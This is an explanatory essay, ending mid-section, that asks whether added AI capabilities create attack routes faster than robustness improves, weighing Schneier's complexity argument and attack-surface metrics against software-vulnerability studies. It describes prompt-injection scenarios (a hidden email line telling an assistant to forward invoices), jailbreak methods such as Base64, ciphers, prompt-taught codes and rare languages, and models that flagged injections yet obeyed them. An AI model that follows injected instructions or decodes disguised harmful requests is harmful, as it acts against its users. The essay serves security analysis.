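# Do added AI capabilities create more ways to attack a system than better robustness removes?

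## The argument and the terms it uses

Security engineers have long held that complexity makes a computer system harder to protect. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. Each capability that a developer adds to an AI system, such as web access, image input or memory, may give attackers another way to feed hostile material to the model. Developers also train models to resist such material and build controls around the models. Researchers disagree about whether that resistance grows as fast as the number of ways to attack.

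Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. At first the chatbot reads only the messages its user types, so only the user can give it hostile text, and it can only print an answer. The company then turns it into an assistant that reads the user's email to draft replies, opens web pages to look things up, and keeps notes on earlier conversations. Now anyone who knows the user's email address or publishes a page the assistant might open can put text in front of the model. A stranger could send an email with a line in white type telling the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. If the assistant copies that line into its notes, the model may read it again weeks later, after the user has deleted the email.

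The model is the same throughout. It may refuse the same share of hostile instructions as before, but it now receives them from many more people.

### Terms

The email assistant supplies an example for each term that the argument needs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | All the points at which an attacker can put data into a system, take data out of it or influence what it does | The assistant's inbox, browser, notes and outgoing mail |
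| Input channel | One route by which content reaches the model | The inbox |
| Capability | Something the system can do; it may come from the model itself or from what a developer connects to it | Summarising a long thread (the model); sending mail (a connected tool) |
| Agent | A model that takes actions through tools over several steps, with limited human direction | Asked to arrange a trip, the assistant searches, books and mails the itinerary |
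| Jailbreak | An input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse | The user wraps a request for weapon instructions in a short story |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in content the model reads for a user, which the model follows as if the user had given them | The line in white type |
| Adaptive attacker | An attacker who changes the attack in response to the defence and to the model's replies | The sender notices that the white type failed and rewrites it as a notice from the IT department |
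| Per-input robustness | How rarely a single hostile input makes the system misbehave | The assistant obeys one hostile email in 200 |
| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal | Invoices leave the company in 3 of 100 test runs |
| Representation-level defence | A defence that acts on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading), not on the text going in or out | A monitor halts the assistant when those numbers resemble the ones recorded during known attacks |
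| Severity | How much harm a successful attack does, as distinct from how likely it is to succeed | A leaked lunch menu against a leaked payroll |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Formal measures of attack surface do more than list these points, but the list is enough to follow the argument.

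Attack success rates need more care because the unit varies. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, counts trajectories, which are an agent's complete runs through a task. On average across the models tested, 19.6% of the attacked runs were marked as compromised by a language model judge, and 15.4% by a simpler heuristic. Neither figure measures the chance that an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds.

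Sources also use "prompt injection" differently. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use it for a set of techniques for embedding malicious instructions in a model's inputs. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, extends the term to users who talk a chatbot out of its own safeguards, which the table lists as jailbreaks. The difference matters here because a jailbreak can be done through the user's message box, without any new channel.

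### Where the claim comes from

The general claim is older than language models, and its best-known advocate is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *A Plea for Simplicity*, Schneier (1999) called complexity the worst enemy of security and predicted that security would get worse as systems became more complex and more interconnected. He had used almost the same words a few weeks earlier in a Slashdot interview, which Lawrence (2000) quoted in *Security*, a post to a mailing list about online games. In the interview he conceded that many simple systems also fail badly, but said that simple failures are simple to avoid.

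Schneier argues in the essay that a system with more options, functions, interfaces and interactions is harder to analyse, and that only analysis can establish whether it is secure. Ordinary testing suits features, because a tester can check that a program does what it should. Security concerns what a program must never do, under inputs that nobody has thought of yet, so a system can pass its tests and still break on an untested input. Schneier also wrote that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw, which is too strong if taken literally, since testers do find such flaws.

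Four months later Schneier put numbers to the idea in his newsletter. Schneier on Security (2000) lists five reasons why complexity hurts. Larger programs contain more bugs, and some share of those bugs affects security. Complex systems consist of modules, and security often fails where two modules meet. The remaining reasons are that complex systems are harder to test, to understand and to analyse. For testing he gave an example with on-off settings. A system with *n* such settings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of settings that might interact, and 2ⁿ configurations altogether:

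| Settings | Pairs | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | about a million |
| 30 | 435 | about a billion |

Tripling the number of settings multiplies the number of pairs by almost ten and the number of configurations by about a million. Because a single weakness can compromise the whole system, Schneier concluded that complex systems are unavoidably insecure.

The arithmetic gives the number of interactions where a flaw could occur, but only studies that count software flaws can show how many actually go wrong. It does show that the work of checking them can outgrow any realistic budget. Schneier saw two ways to respond: accept ever more features and ever less security, or slow down and simplify. Steven Bellovin (2020), in lecture slides at Columbia University, added that some programs, such as browsers for today's web, cannot be simple, so engineers should put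 security boundaries around the complex code.

### The argument in steps

Writers on AI security usually state one or two parts of the argument and leave the rest implicit. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. Added capabilities open channels that attackers can write to.
2. Each channel adds inputs that cause misbehaviour and that existing defences do not stop.
3. These inputs grow faster than per-input robustness improves.

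Conclusion: more capable systems are easier to exploit overall.

Each step can fail separately. A model that gets better at arithmetic gains a capability without opening a channel, so premise 1 holds for connections to the outside world but much less clearly for skills. Premise 2 requires that hostile content on the new channel works, and a simple restriction sometimes makes it less effective. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of injections against models that generate compliance documents, reports that attacks meant to break the output format were less effective than others, probably because the format prohibited extra fields. They were still 61% to 71% effective.

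Premise 3 is the hardest to establish because it compares two rates of change. If an assistant receives ten times as many hostile messages but obeys a tenth as large a share of them, it is compromised about as often as before. The conclusion also covers only how likely an attack is to succeed. Giving the assistant access to the company's bank account could make an attack far more severe without changing its likelihood of success.

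Premises 1 and 2 alone support a weak version of the argument, that risk rises with capability unless someone does compensating work. The strong version, that this work cannot keep up, also needs premise 3. A developer who accepts the weak version would plan security work for every new tool, while one who accepts the strong version would conclude that no amount of such work is enough and that the only safe choice is to leave the tool out.

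### Who asserts which version

Premise 1 is widely accepted, though some papers state it more strongly than others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) claims that attackers gain more to exploit from every design choice that gives an agent abilities a chatbot lacks. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) claims only that each point where an agent interacts with tools, memory or other agents *can* introduce new opportunities for attack. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), the attack surface grows as an agent moves from having no tools, to a fixed and curated set, to any tool it chooses. The surface also grows as the agent's access to sensitive data goes from none to arbitrary, and the survey expects breaches to become more severe as that access increases.

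The boldest claim about growth comes from Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They write that as an agent adds tools, memory, credentials and links to other agents, its attack surface grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum. For example, an agent with three tools, two memory stores and four partner agents has nine additions but 24 ways of combining one of each kind. Their best support is that harmless tools can be combined to do harm. A file reader and an email sender are each harmless, but together they can carry documents out of the company. However, they offer no unit or measurement of attack surface, and many combinations, such as a calculator with a weather service, give an attacker nothing. The product is better read as a count of what needs checking, like Schneier's pairs of settings.

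The same book's running example also shows why it belongs with the weak version. Three agents process complaints at a state revenue office. A citizen's scanned attachment contains text, invisible in the image but readable by the model, that orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the attachment, the next drafts the closure of the case, and the last can issue payments. No component malfunctions. The book then calculates the effect of controls, assuming an 8% chance at each handoff that the request exceeds the authority of the agent making it. Without controls, the final action after eight handoffs falls outside the original authority in 1 − 0.92⁸, or 48.7%, of tasks. A check at each handoff that refuses 95% of the excess requests lowers this to 3.16%, and a last check on the action itself, which stops 90% of what remains, lowers it to 0.32%. These inputs are illustrative. The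 formula also treats the handoffs as independent, although a single attacker who controls the original document could influence all of them.

Most of the recent technical literature takes a similar position. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) says that expanding an agent's capability directly increases its attack surface, and concludes that developers should design safety and capability together. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, finds that no single safeguard suffices but expects systematic engineering to make a broad attack surface manageable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four widely used OpenClaw-type assistants, which combine broad tool use and third-party add-ons with access to the user's data. It judges some capabilities insecure by design, which partly supports the strong version,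 but finds that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the vulnerabilities.

Schneier and Barath Raghavan come closest to the strong version. Their essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) takes its name from observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. An agent runs the same cycle, but attackers can supply part of what it observes. They attribute the problem to the way language models process text. Trusted commands and untrusted data arrive in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, and nothing marks which tokens carry authority. A developer can put delimiters around untrusted text, but an attacker can type delimiters too, and adding a second model creates a second target. They argue that the access to the whole web that makes an agent competitive is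 also its attack surface. "Every capability corrupts," they write, and they propose a trilemma in which an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure.

The January 2026 essay in Schneier on Security calls prompt injection an unsolvable problem that gets worse as AI systems gain tools and independence. A few lines later, however, the authors say they do not know whether a model that takes commands and untrusted input through the same channel could ever be immune, or whether more sophisticated models will handle context better. The earlier claim is therefore a conjecture about current designs. For a drive-through restaurant, they suggest an agent trained narrowly on food orders that refers everything else to a manager. This gains security by giving up capability.

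Advocates of the weak version can distrust the model as much as Schneier and Raghavan do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, argues that developers must treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it. The paper analyses eleven real attacks and describes how established principles of systems security could have prevented them. The two sides disagree about whether such rules can contain a compromised model and still leave the agent useful.

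### The rival view

Some researchers expect capability to help the defender, which would undercut premise 3. A model that understands documents better may also recognise that a sentence inside an invoice has no authority to change the price. In one case in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a document contained text meant to override a quoted price with one cent. The model dismissed it as a suspected prompt injection and used the real total of $11,040. Larger models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI resisted injections better than the other models in that study, although some models that caught a problem still leaked information in their raw output. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) also predicts that agents will identify threats and carry out security policies on their own, but warns that security research lags behind what agents can do.

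Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) assert the reverse in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They write that larger and better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks. The attacker uses the model's own comparative judgments to improve these jailbreaks step by step, so a model with better judgment gives better guidance. They collected 93 threats from incident databases and published papers but did not compare large and small models under controlled conditions, so the claim needs separate testing.

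Direct comparisons do not clearly support either side. In *INFUSE*, the judge marked 26.3% of attacked runs as compromised for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections in web pages, found that closed-source models identified attacks most often (25.1%), followed by medium-sized models (20.7%), large models (13.8%) and small models (4.8%). Some models warned of the injection and followed it anyway. Attacks on small models sometimes failed only because a long page kept the model from producing any usable output. GPT-5-Nano's low figure may similarly be partly because the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

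## Attack surface, complexity and capability as separate quantities

Premise 1 links capability to attack surface, while Schneier's older argument links complexity to insecurity. Capability, complexity and attack surface often rise together, because a new feature usually needs new code and a new connection, but a developer can change one without changing the others. Complexity, meaning the number of a system's parts and the ways they interact, adds to the attack surface only where an attacker can reach it. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) gives the example of Windows installation routines, which remain after setup but are unlikely to affect security because nothing calls them again.

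### Howard's count

Attempts to measure attack surface grew out of a question at Microsoft about how much more secure the next version of a product would be than the one on sale. Howard (2003) reported in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* that neither his team nor the academics he asked could define the answer. He therefore measured exposure by counting the features an attacker could try, whether or not they had flaws.

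His team used old vulnerabilities to draw up a list of 17 kinds of feature that attackers tend to use on Windows, such as open network connections, services that start by default and guest accounts. Each has a weight between 0.1 for a low threat and 1.0 for a severe one, and the score is the weighted total. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, sets out the weights in detail. An installed service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so the same program can add 0.4 or 2.1 depending only on its settings.

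Howard's results for Windows were:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Windows NT 4 | 316.9 |
| Windows NT 4 with the package that adds a web server | 597.9 |
| Windows 2000 (web server on by default) | 348.9 |
| Windows Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Windows Server 2003 with a web server | 188.8 |
| Windows XP | 189.5 |
| Windows XP with its firewall on | 124.4 |

Adding a web server raised the attack surface score of Windows NT 4 by 281 points and that of Windows Server 2003 by only 15. The capability was much the same, but Microsoft had redesigned the web server between the two releases. Turning on the firewall in Windows XP cut the score by about a third, even though it added a running component.

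Howard worked for the company whose products he scored, and the evidence that his scores track real attacks is anecdotal. Howard and colleagues point to Code Red and Nimda, two worms that put NT 4 machines at far greater risk if the web server was installed. Many affected users of Windows 2000, including one of the paper's authors, did not know they were running a web server, so they were exposed to attack through a capability they were not using.

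The paper also warns against relying on the total. A system with many open connections and few guest accounts can score the same as one with the reverse, although the two need different protection.

### Damage potential against effort

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later replaced the Windows list with a general rule. A resource belongs to the attack surface if an attacker can use it to send data into the system or get data out. They distinguished methods (functions that receive or send data), channels (connections to the outside) and data items (stored content, such as files). Each resource counts for the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort needed to use it:

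Attack surface = ( Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) )

Here *m* runs over the methods, *c* over the channels and *i* over the data items, while *d* is damage potential and *e* is effort. Manadhata and Wing estimated a method's damage potential from the privileges it runs with, and effort from the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Methods, channels and data items each have their own total, which avoids adding unlike things together.

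The following example compares a plain chatbot with an agent that also handles email. It uses invented scores and omits the browser for brevity.

| Resource | Kind | Damage | Effort | Ratio | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the user | Method | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Both |
| Reading incoming mail | Method | 3 | 1 | 3 | Agent |
| Sending mail | Method | 4 | 2 | 2 | Agent |
| Chat window | Channel | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Both |
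| Inbox | Channel | 3 | 1 | 3 | Agent |
| Saved notes | Data item | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | Agent |

The chatbot's attack surface is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the agent's is (5.5, 3.5, 0.5). If the company makes the user approve every outgoing message, the effort needed to misuse the mail function might rise from 2 to 4. The function's contribution would then fall from 2 to 1, and the agent's first total from 5.5 to 4.5.

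If the company instead installs a better language model, neither the table nor the totals change, even if the new model obeys half as many hostile emails, because the measure covers exposure but not per-input robustness. It also includes severity, through the damage score, so a higher total can mean easier attacks, more harmful attacks or more places to attack.

### Why these measures fit language models badly

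Howard noticed that a developer could cheat his count by routing many functions through a single entry point. A language model is designed this way. Users translate letters, write programs and send mail through one text box, which counts as one channel however much the model can do with the input. Howard and colleagues wrote that a connection carrying several complex protocols should count for more than one carrying a single protocol. By the same reasoning, a text channel should count for more with each language and format the model can read, but their formula has no term for this.

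The number of possible inputs is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different messages of 1,000 tokens. A network port accepts a huge number of inputs too, but ordinary software, unlike a language model, can sort its inputs by explicit rules. For example, Howard and colleagues describe a flaw that let the Windows component for displaying web pages run code hidden in an embedded object longer than 512 bytes. Attackers could reach the flaw through the browser or the mail program, but a length check in the shared component would stop every oversized object from both.

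An email assistant should obey its user and ignore instructions in the mail, but no such check can enforce that rule. Whether a sentence is an instruction, and whose it is, depends on its meaning and context. If a developer blocks particular phrases, an attacker can reword them.

The same paper calls data that a program can run an *executable*, and the function that runs it an *eval function*. An administrator who disables macros in a word processor removes one eval function and can still read the documents. A language model has no comparable setting, because it receives instructions and data in the single token sequence that Schneier and Raghavan described, and any text in that sequence may act as an instruction. Developers can train the model to treat instructions and data differently, but this only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong text and does not enforce a boundary.

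### Inputs that open when the model improves

Suppose the company installs a better model behind the same text box. This adds no channel, but an attacker may be able to use inputs that did not work before. The classic example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used in *Jailbroken* (2023). Most people can't read a question written in Base64, but a model that has seen enough of it can read the question and answer.

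Their explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. A model first learns from a large and varied body of text, which probably includes Base64. Safety training comes later and uses a narrower set of examples, probably with few or no encoded requests. The model can therefore understand a harmful request in a form it hasn't been trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' safety tests. They labelled the responses by hand and counted a response as unclear if it was off topic or based on a misreading of the request.

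| Model | Answered the Base64 request | Refused | Unclear | Answered the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the encoded requests mainly because it could not read them. The stronger models could read them and often complied, although they refused nearly all the same requests in plain English. GPT-4 still struggled with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and 62% of its responses were unclear. The paper suggested that GPT-5 might be able to read ROT13, and that scaling might lead to a "combinatorially growing attack surface", meaning the model capabilities that a defender must cover. Howard's count would not measure this growth.

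The same experiment provides some evidence for the combinatorial part of the claim. Base64 alone succeeded on 34% of the requests to GPT-4. Adding two other tricks, one that dictated how the answer began and one that forbade the usual refusal phrases, raised the success rate to 56%. Combined attacks did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow them.

However, the experiment does not show that the stronger models were easier to attack overall. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% of those to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3. An attacker who could try every method succeeded on all 32 requests with each of the three models. The models also differed in their safety training, so capability may not explain the whole gap in the Base64 results.

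Later work supports the link between a model's understanding and its vulnerability to attack. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) asked models to write their answers in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The cipher almost doubled the attack success rate in cases where the model understood the question. It made no notable difference across all cases, probably because the models often could not handle the cipher. The researchers expected this failure to become less common as models improved.

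In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrapped multiple-choice science questions in jailbreaks, most of which used ciphers, and measured how well several newer Claude models still answered. Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Across three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.793). The study shows that stronger models can use more encodings, but accuracy on exam questions does not measure how often a model would comply with a harmful request.

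Attackers can teach a model new codes within the prompt, as *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) showed, so they are not limited to those it learned in training. Swapping the 26 letters of the alphabet among themselves already gives about 4 × 10²⁶ possible codes. Most of these are minor variations on one trick, so a defence that recognised the trick could cover many at once, which a list of forbidden codes could not.

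Attackers can use rare languages in a similar way. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) describes attacks in languages with little training text. The model can still understand the prompt, but its guardrails work best in plain English and may miss the request. Improving a model's grasp of such a language helps its speakers, but it also gives attackers another usable way to make the same request unless safety training improves too.

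*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies mismatched generalisation to combined attacks. It hypothesises that a model can resist several techniques one at a time but fail when an attacker combines them, because safety training did not cover the combination.

Better decoding can also help the defender. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) describes a defence that transcribes any text in an image and restates encoded material in plain words before a safety filter checks it. The filter then has to recognise one plain request instead of many disguised versions of it. If the request passes, the model answers the original input. The decoder is the weak point, because it must be able to read whatever the main model can read. Wei and colleagues had already argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64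 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

### Longer inputs, reading and writing

A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) enlarges existing channels, since the same inbox can deliver a longer hostile email. It also gives attackers more room to teach the model a new code.

Tools differ in the direction data flows. A tool that reads, such as web search, brings in text that strangers may have written. A tool that writes, such as email, lets an attacker who has already misled the model act on the outside world, so it mainly affects how severe an attack is. The division is not strict, because a browser that only fetches pages can still leak a password if the model includes it in the web address it requests.

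Premise 1 therefore needs broader wording: added capabilities may open channels, enlarge existing ones or let the model interpret more of the inputs they carry. Some capabilities have little effect of any kind. The table below lists each capability's direct effect, assuming the rest of the system stays the same.

| Capability | Adds a channel | Enlarges a channel | Makes more inputs meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
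| Better arithmetic | No | No | Hardly |
| Reading Base64 or another cipher | No | No | Yes |
| Learning a new code from the prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Understanding a rare language | No | No | Yes |
| Larger context window | No | Yes | Sometimes, by leaving room to teach a code |
| Image input | Yes | No | Yes, if the model can read text in pictures |
| Reading email or web pages | Yes | No | No |
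| Saved notes | Yes, across conversations | No | No |
| Sending email | Yes, outward | No | No |

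## Whether complex software has more vulnerabilities

Howard's score measures exposure rather than flaws, but Schneier's claim implies that complex programs contain more flaws. Researchers have tested this on ordinary software by comparing complexity measures with records of known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a system's security rules. Most found a link, but its strength varies widely, and program size may explain much of it.

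### Three measures

*Lines of code* is the length of a program, usually without blank lines and comments.

*Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of linearly independent paths through a program. For a single function, this is normally the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Suppose a function in the email assistant checks whether a message has an attachment and then whether the attachment is too large. It makes two decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. More decisions mean more cases to test, so a tester is more likely to miss one.

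*Code churn* is how much a program's code changes. Researchers measure it by counting either the lines developers add and delete or the number of times developers submit changes, called check-ins.

### Finding the vulnerable files

Early evidence that complex software has more vulnerabilities was weak. In *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?* (2008), Shin and Williams compared nine complexity measures with security problems in Mozilla's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs embedded in web pages. The highest correlation was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a companion paper, *An empirical model to predict security vulnerabilities using code complexity metrics* (2008), they used the same measures to predict which code was vulnerable. The predictions raised few false alarms but missed many vulnerable parts.

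Shin, Meneely and colleagues then studied far more code in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, a 2009 manuscript published in a journal in 2011. They examined 34 releases of the Firefox browser and one release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each release had more than three million lines. They counted a file as vulnerable if developers patched at least one vulnerability in it after release, which was true of 1.4% of the Linux files and a smaller share of the Firefox files.

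In both projects, vulnerable files tended to be longer, contain more decisions, depend more on other code and have fewer comments per line. The researchers also tested how well each measure could tell a developer which files to inspect. The manuscript gives these results:

| Measure | Firefox: vulnerable files found | Firefox: files to inspect | Linux: vulnerable files found | Linux: files to inspect |
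|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 79.0% | 28.7% | 84.4% | 36.2% |
| Cyclomatic complexity, summed over the file | 76.8% | 32.9% | 82.8% | 32.3% |
| Number of check-ins | 81.5% | 20.0% | 81.3% | 21.2% |
| Number of developers who changed the file | 82.9% | 21.5% | 81.3% | 23.5% |
| Selected measures combined | 70.8% | 10.9% | 68.8% | 13.0% |

Choosing 28.7% of the Firefox files by length found 79.0% of the vulnerable ones, almost three times as many as a random choice would be expected to find. Cyclomatic complexity did slightly worse than length in Firefox and about as well in Linux. The number of check-ins did better than either, so a file's history was more informative than its structure.

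Even so, nearly all the flagged files had no known vulnerability. In Firefox, only about 2 in 100 files flagged by length had one. Such a measure can help a team decide where to look first, but it is weak evidence that any particular file is vulnerable.

### Later studies of the same question

The journal version reported somewhat better predictions. They identified over 80% of the known vulnerable files in both projects, with fewer than 25% false positives, according to *Vulnerability Prediction Based on Weighted Software Network for Secure Software Building* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2019). *Assessing Vulnerability in Smart Contracts* (2024) adds that 24 of the 28 measures were useful predictors.

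Wei, Zhong and colleagues also ran their own test on Firefox 43, in which 616 of 6,835 classes (units of code that group related functions) had vulnerabilities. They combined length and cyclomatic complexity with measures of how strongly classes depended on one another. Their best model found 90.2% of the vulnerable classes and wrongly flagged 9.2% of the others.

The model would probably do worse in use than these rates suggest, because the researchers tested it on equal numbers of vulnerable and other classes. At the same rates, it would flag about 556 vulnerable classes and 571 others across the whole browser, so roughly half the warnings would be false. That is still much better than 2 correct warnings in 100, although the studies counted different units and used different versions of Firefox.

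Results from other software are mixed. *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020) reviews a study of 52 Firefox releases that found correlations slightly above 0.5, compared with 0.30 for the JavaScript engine. Another study it reviews used 2,875 security patches from five projects, including Linux and the Apache web server, and found that complexity measures were generally higher in vulnerable code. However, a Microsoft study by Morrison and colleagues found no significant connection and recommended security-specific measures.

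### Complexity or length

A long file usually contains more decisions than a short one, so a count of decisions partly measures length. If a developer splits a file in two without changing what the program does, each new file has a lower count than the original and looks safer, even though the program is no simpler.

*Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) corrects for file length by dividing a file's cyclomatic complexity by its number of lines, which gives the typical complexity of its code. The totals in the Firefox and Linux table are not corrected for length, so they cannot show whether a complicated file is more dangerous than a simple file of the same length.

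Other measures overlap too. *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) examined 862,517 Java classes and found a correlation of 0.79 between cyclomatic complexity and the number of functions that a class may call in response to a message. A study that links vulnerabilities to ten such measures therefore provides much less than ten independent pieces of evidence.

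The distinction matters less for Schneier's argument than it seems. He gave program size as one of his reasons. But his arithmetic about pairs of settings concerns interactions, which a correlation between program length and vulnerabilities does not test.

### Known flaws and popular code

All these studies count vulnerabilities that someone has found and reported. People search some programs much harder than others, so the counts also reflect how much attention each program gets.

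In *Java vs. PHP*, Walden, Doyle and colleagues compared 25 open-source web applications. The 14 written in PHP had 494 entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, while the 11 written in Java had six. The PHP applications were far more widely used, so Walden and colleagues decided that the entries could not measure security. Instead, they used an automated tool that inspects source code for common mistakes, and it found thousands of possible flaws in the Java applications.

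*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) compared OpenSSL, a widely used library of encryption code, with LibreSSL and BoringSSL, two later versions that other teams had split off from it. The official database listed 153 vulnerabilities for OpenSSL between 2010 and 2020, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. But the paper's own check of the code and project records showed that at least 44 of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities had also affected LibreSSL, and 35 had affected BoringSSL.

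The link between complexity and vulnerabilities could look stronger than it is if large, busy programs attract more researchers. It could look weaker than it is if complicated programs are so hard to analyse that their flaws stay unknown, as would follow from Schneier's argument. In three libraries, Blessing and colleagues found a median of 4.18 years between the release of a vulnerable version and the release of the fix, so recent code can look safer than it is.

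An automated tool avoids the problem of popularity, but it searches only for known kinds of mistake and gives some false warnings. In earlier work, Walden's team found that 18.1% of the tool's warnings about PHP applications were false.

### When programs grow

Walden and colleagues measured the same web applications in 2006 and 2008, so their comparison is also relevant to premise 3. The change in the total number of flaws depends on how fast the code grows and how fast the number of flaws per line falls. The next table covers four kinds of flaw that the tool could detect in both languages.

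| | PHP, 2006 | PHP, 2008 | Java, 2006 | Java, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 870,000 | 1.4 million | 5 million | 11 million |
| Flaws per thousand lines | 6.25 | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| Total flaws | 5,425 | 3,318 | 5,801 | 7,045 |

The PHP and Java programs both grew and had fewer flaws per line. In the PHP programs, the drop in flaws per line more than offset the growth, and the total number of flaws fell by 39%. The Java code more than doubled in size while flaws per line fell by only 45%, so the total rose by 21%. An attacker needs one usable flaw, not a high density of them, so the Java programs may have become less secure despite having fewer flaws per line.

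The PHP result is less encouraging than it appears, because three projects produced most of the decrease and most of the others had more flaws per line in 2008 than in 2006. The total rose from 7,730 to 8,459 when the count included every kind of flaw the tool could detect in PHP.

Complexity explained little of the difference between projects. Maximum cyclomatic complexity and the depth of nested decisions were each significantly correlated with the change in flaw density for Java, but neither was for PHP. In 2006, the PHP projects had between 0.03 and 121.4 flaws per thousand lines, a range far larger than the difference between the two languages.

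The earlier studies that Walden and colleagues review also disagree. They cite Shin as finding weak correlations in Mozilla, and Nagappan and colleagues as finding strong ones in three of five projects. But Shin and colleagues describe what appears to be the same Nagappan study as one of defects in general, which may not follow the same pattern as security flaws.

OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, is the main counterexample. *Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, studied about eight years of its history and, according to Walden and colleagues, found that security issues decreased over time. Li and colleagues found an increase in Mozilla and Apache. The OpenBSD result suggests that sustained repair can remove flaws faster than new code adds them, at least among known flaws, so it does not refute the claim that complexity adds flaws.

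### When developers remove code

Correlations cannot show that complexity causes vulnerabilities. Difficult tasks may both require complicated code and lead to mistakes, so simplifying the code might not remove the flaws. A better test would change the amount of code and see whether the number of flaws changes. Blessing and colleagues found something close to such a test in the history of OpenSSL.

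They first compared how much code four versions added with how many vulnerabilities those versions introduced:

| OpenSSL version | Released | Net lines added | Vulnerabilities introduced | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | 2005 | 23,174 | 28 | 1.20 |
| 1.0.0 | 2010 | 15,510 | 12 | 0.77 |
| 1.0.1 | 2012 | 18,766 | 33 | 1.76 |
| 1.0.2 | 2015 | 22,236 | 25 | 1.12 |

On average, OpenSSL gained about one known vulnerability for every thousand lines. The paper reports a strong rank correlation of 0.8 between lines and vulnerabilities, but the figures in the table give 0.4. A rank correlation compares the order of the versions on the two measures. The ranks differ by 1, 0, 2 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 6, so the standard formula gives 1 − (6 × 6)/(4 × 15) = 0.4.

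Even 0.8 would be weak evidence with four versions, because two unrelated orders would produce a value at least that high by chance one time in six. Average cyclomatic complexity also barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.9, so the comparison is about how much code was added, not how complicated it was.

In the abstract of their later paper, *Cryptography in the Wild*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2024) dropped the word "strong" and referred only to a correlation. The older wording still appears, for example in *Complexity vs. security* (Gutmann, 2026), a post to a cryptography mailing list.

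Their better evidence comes from code that developers deleted. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read the private memory of web servers. Two teams then copied the library and cut it down. LibreSSL's developers removed 22% of the code, mostly support for old systems and outdated encryption methods. Google's developers removed 70% to make BoringSSL, which had to serve only Google's products.

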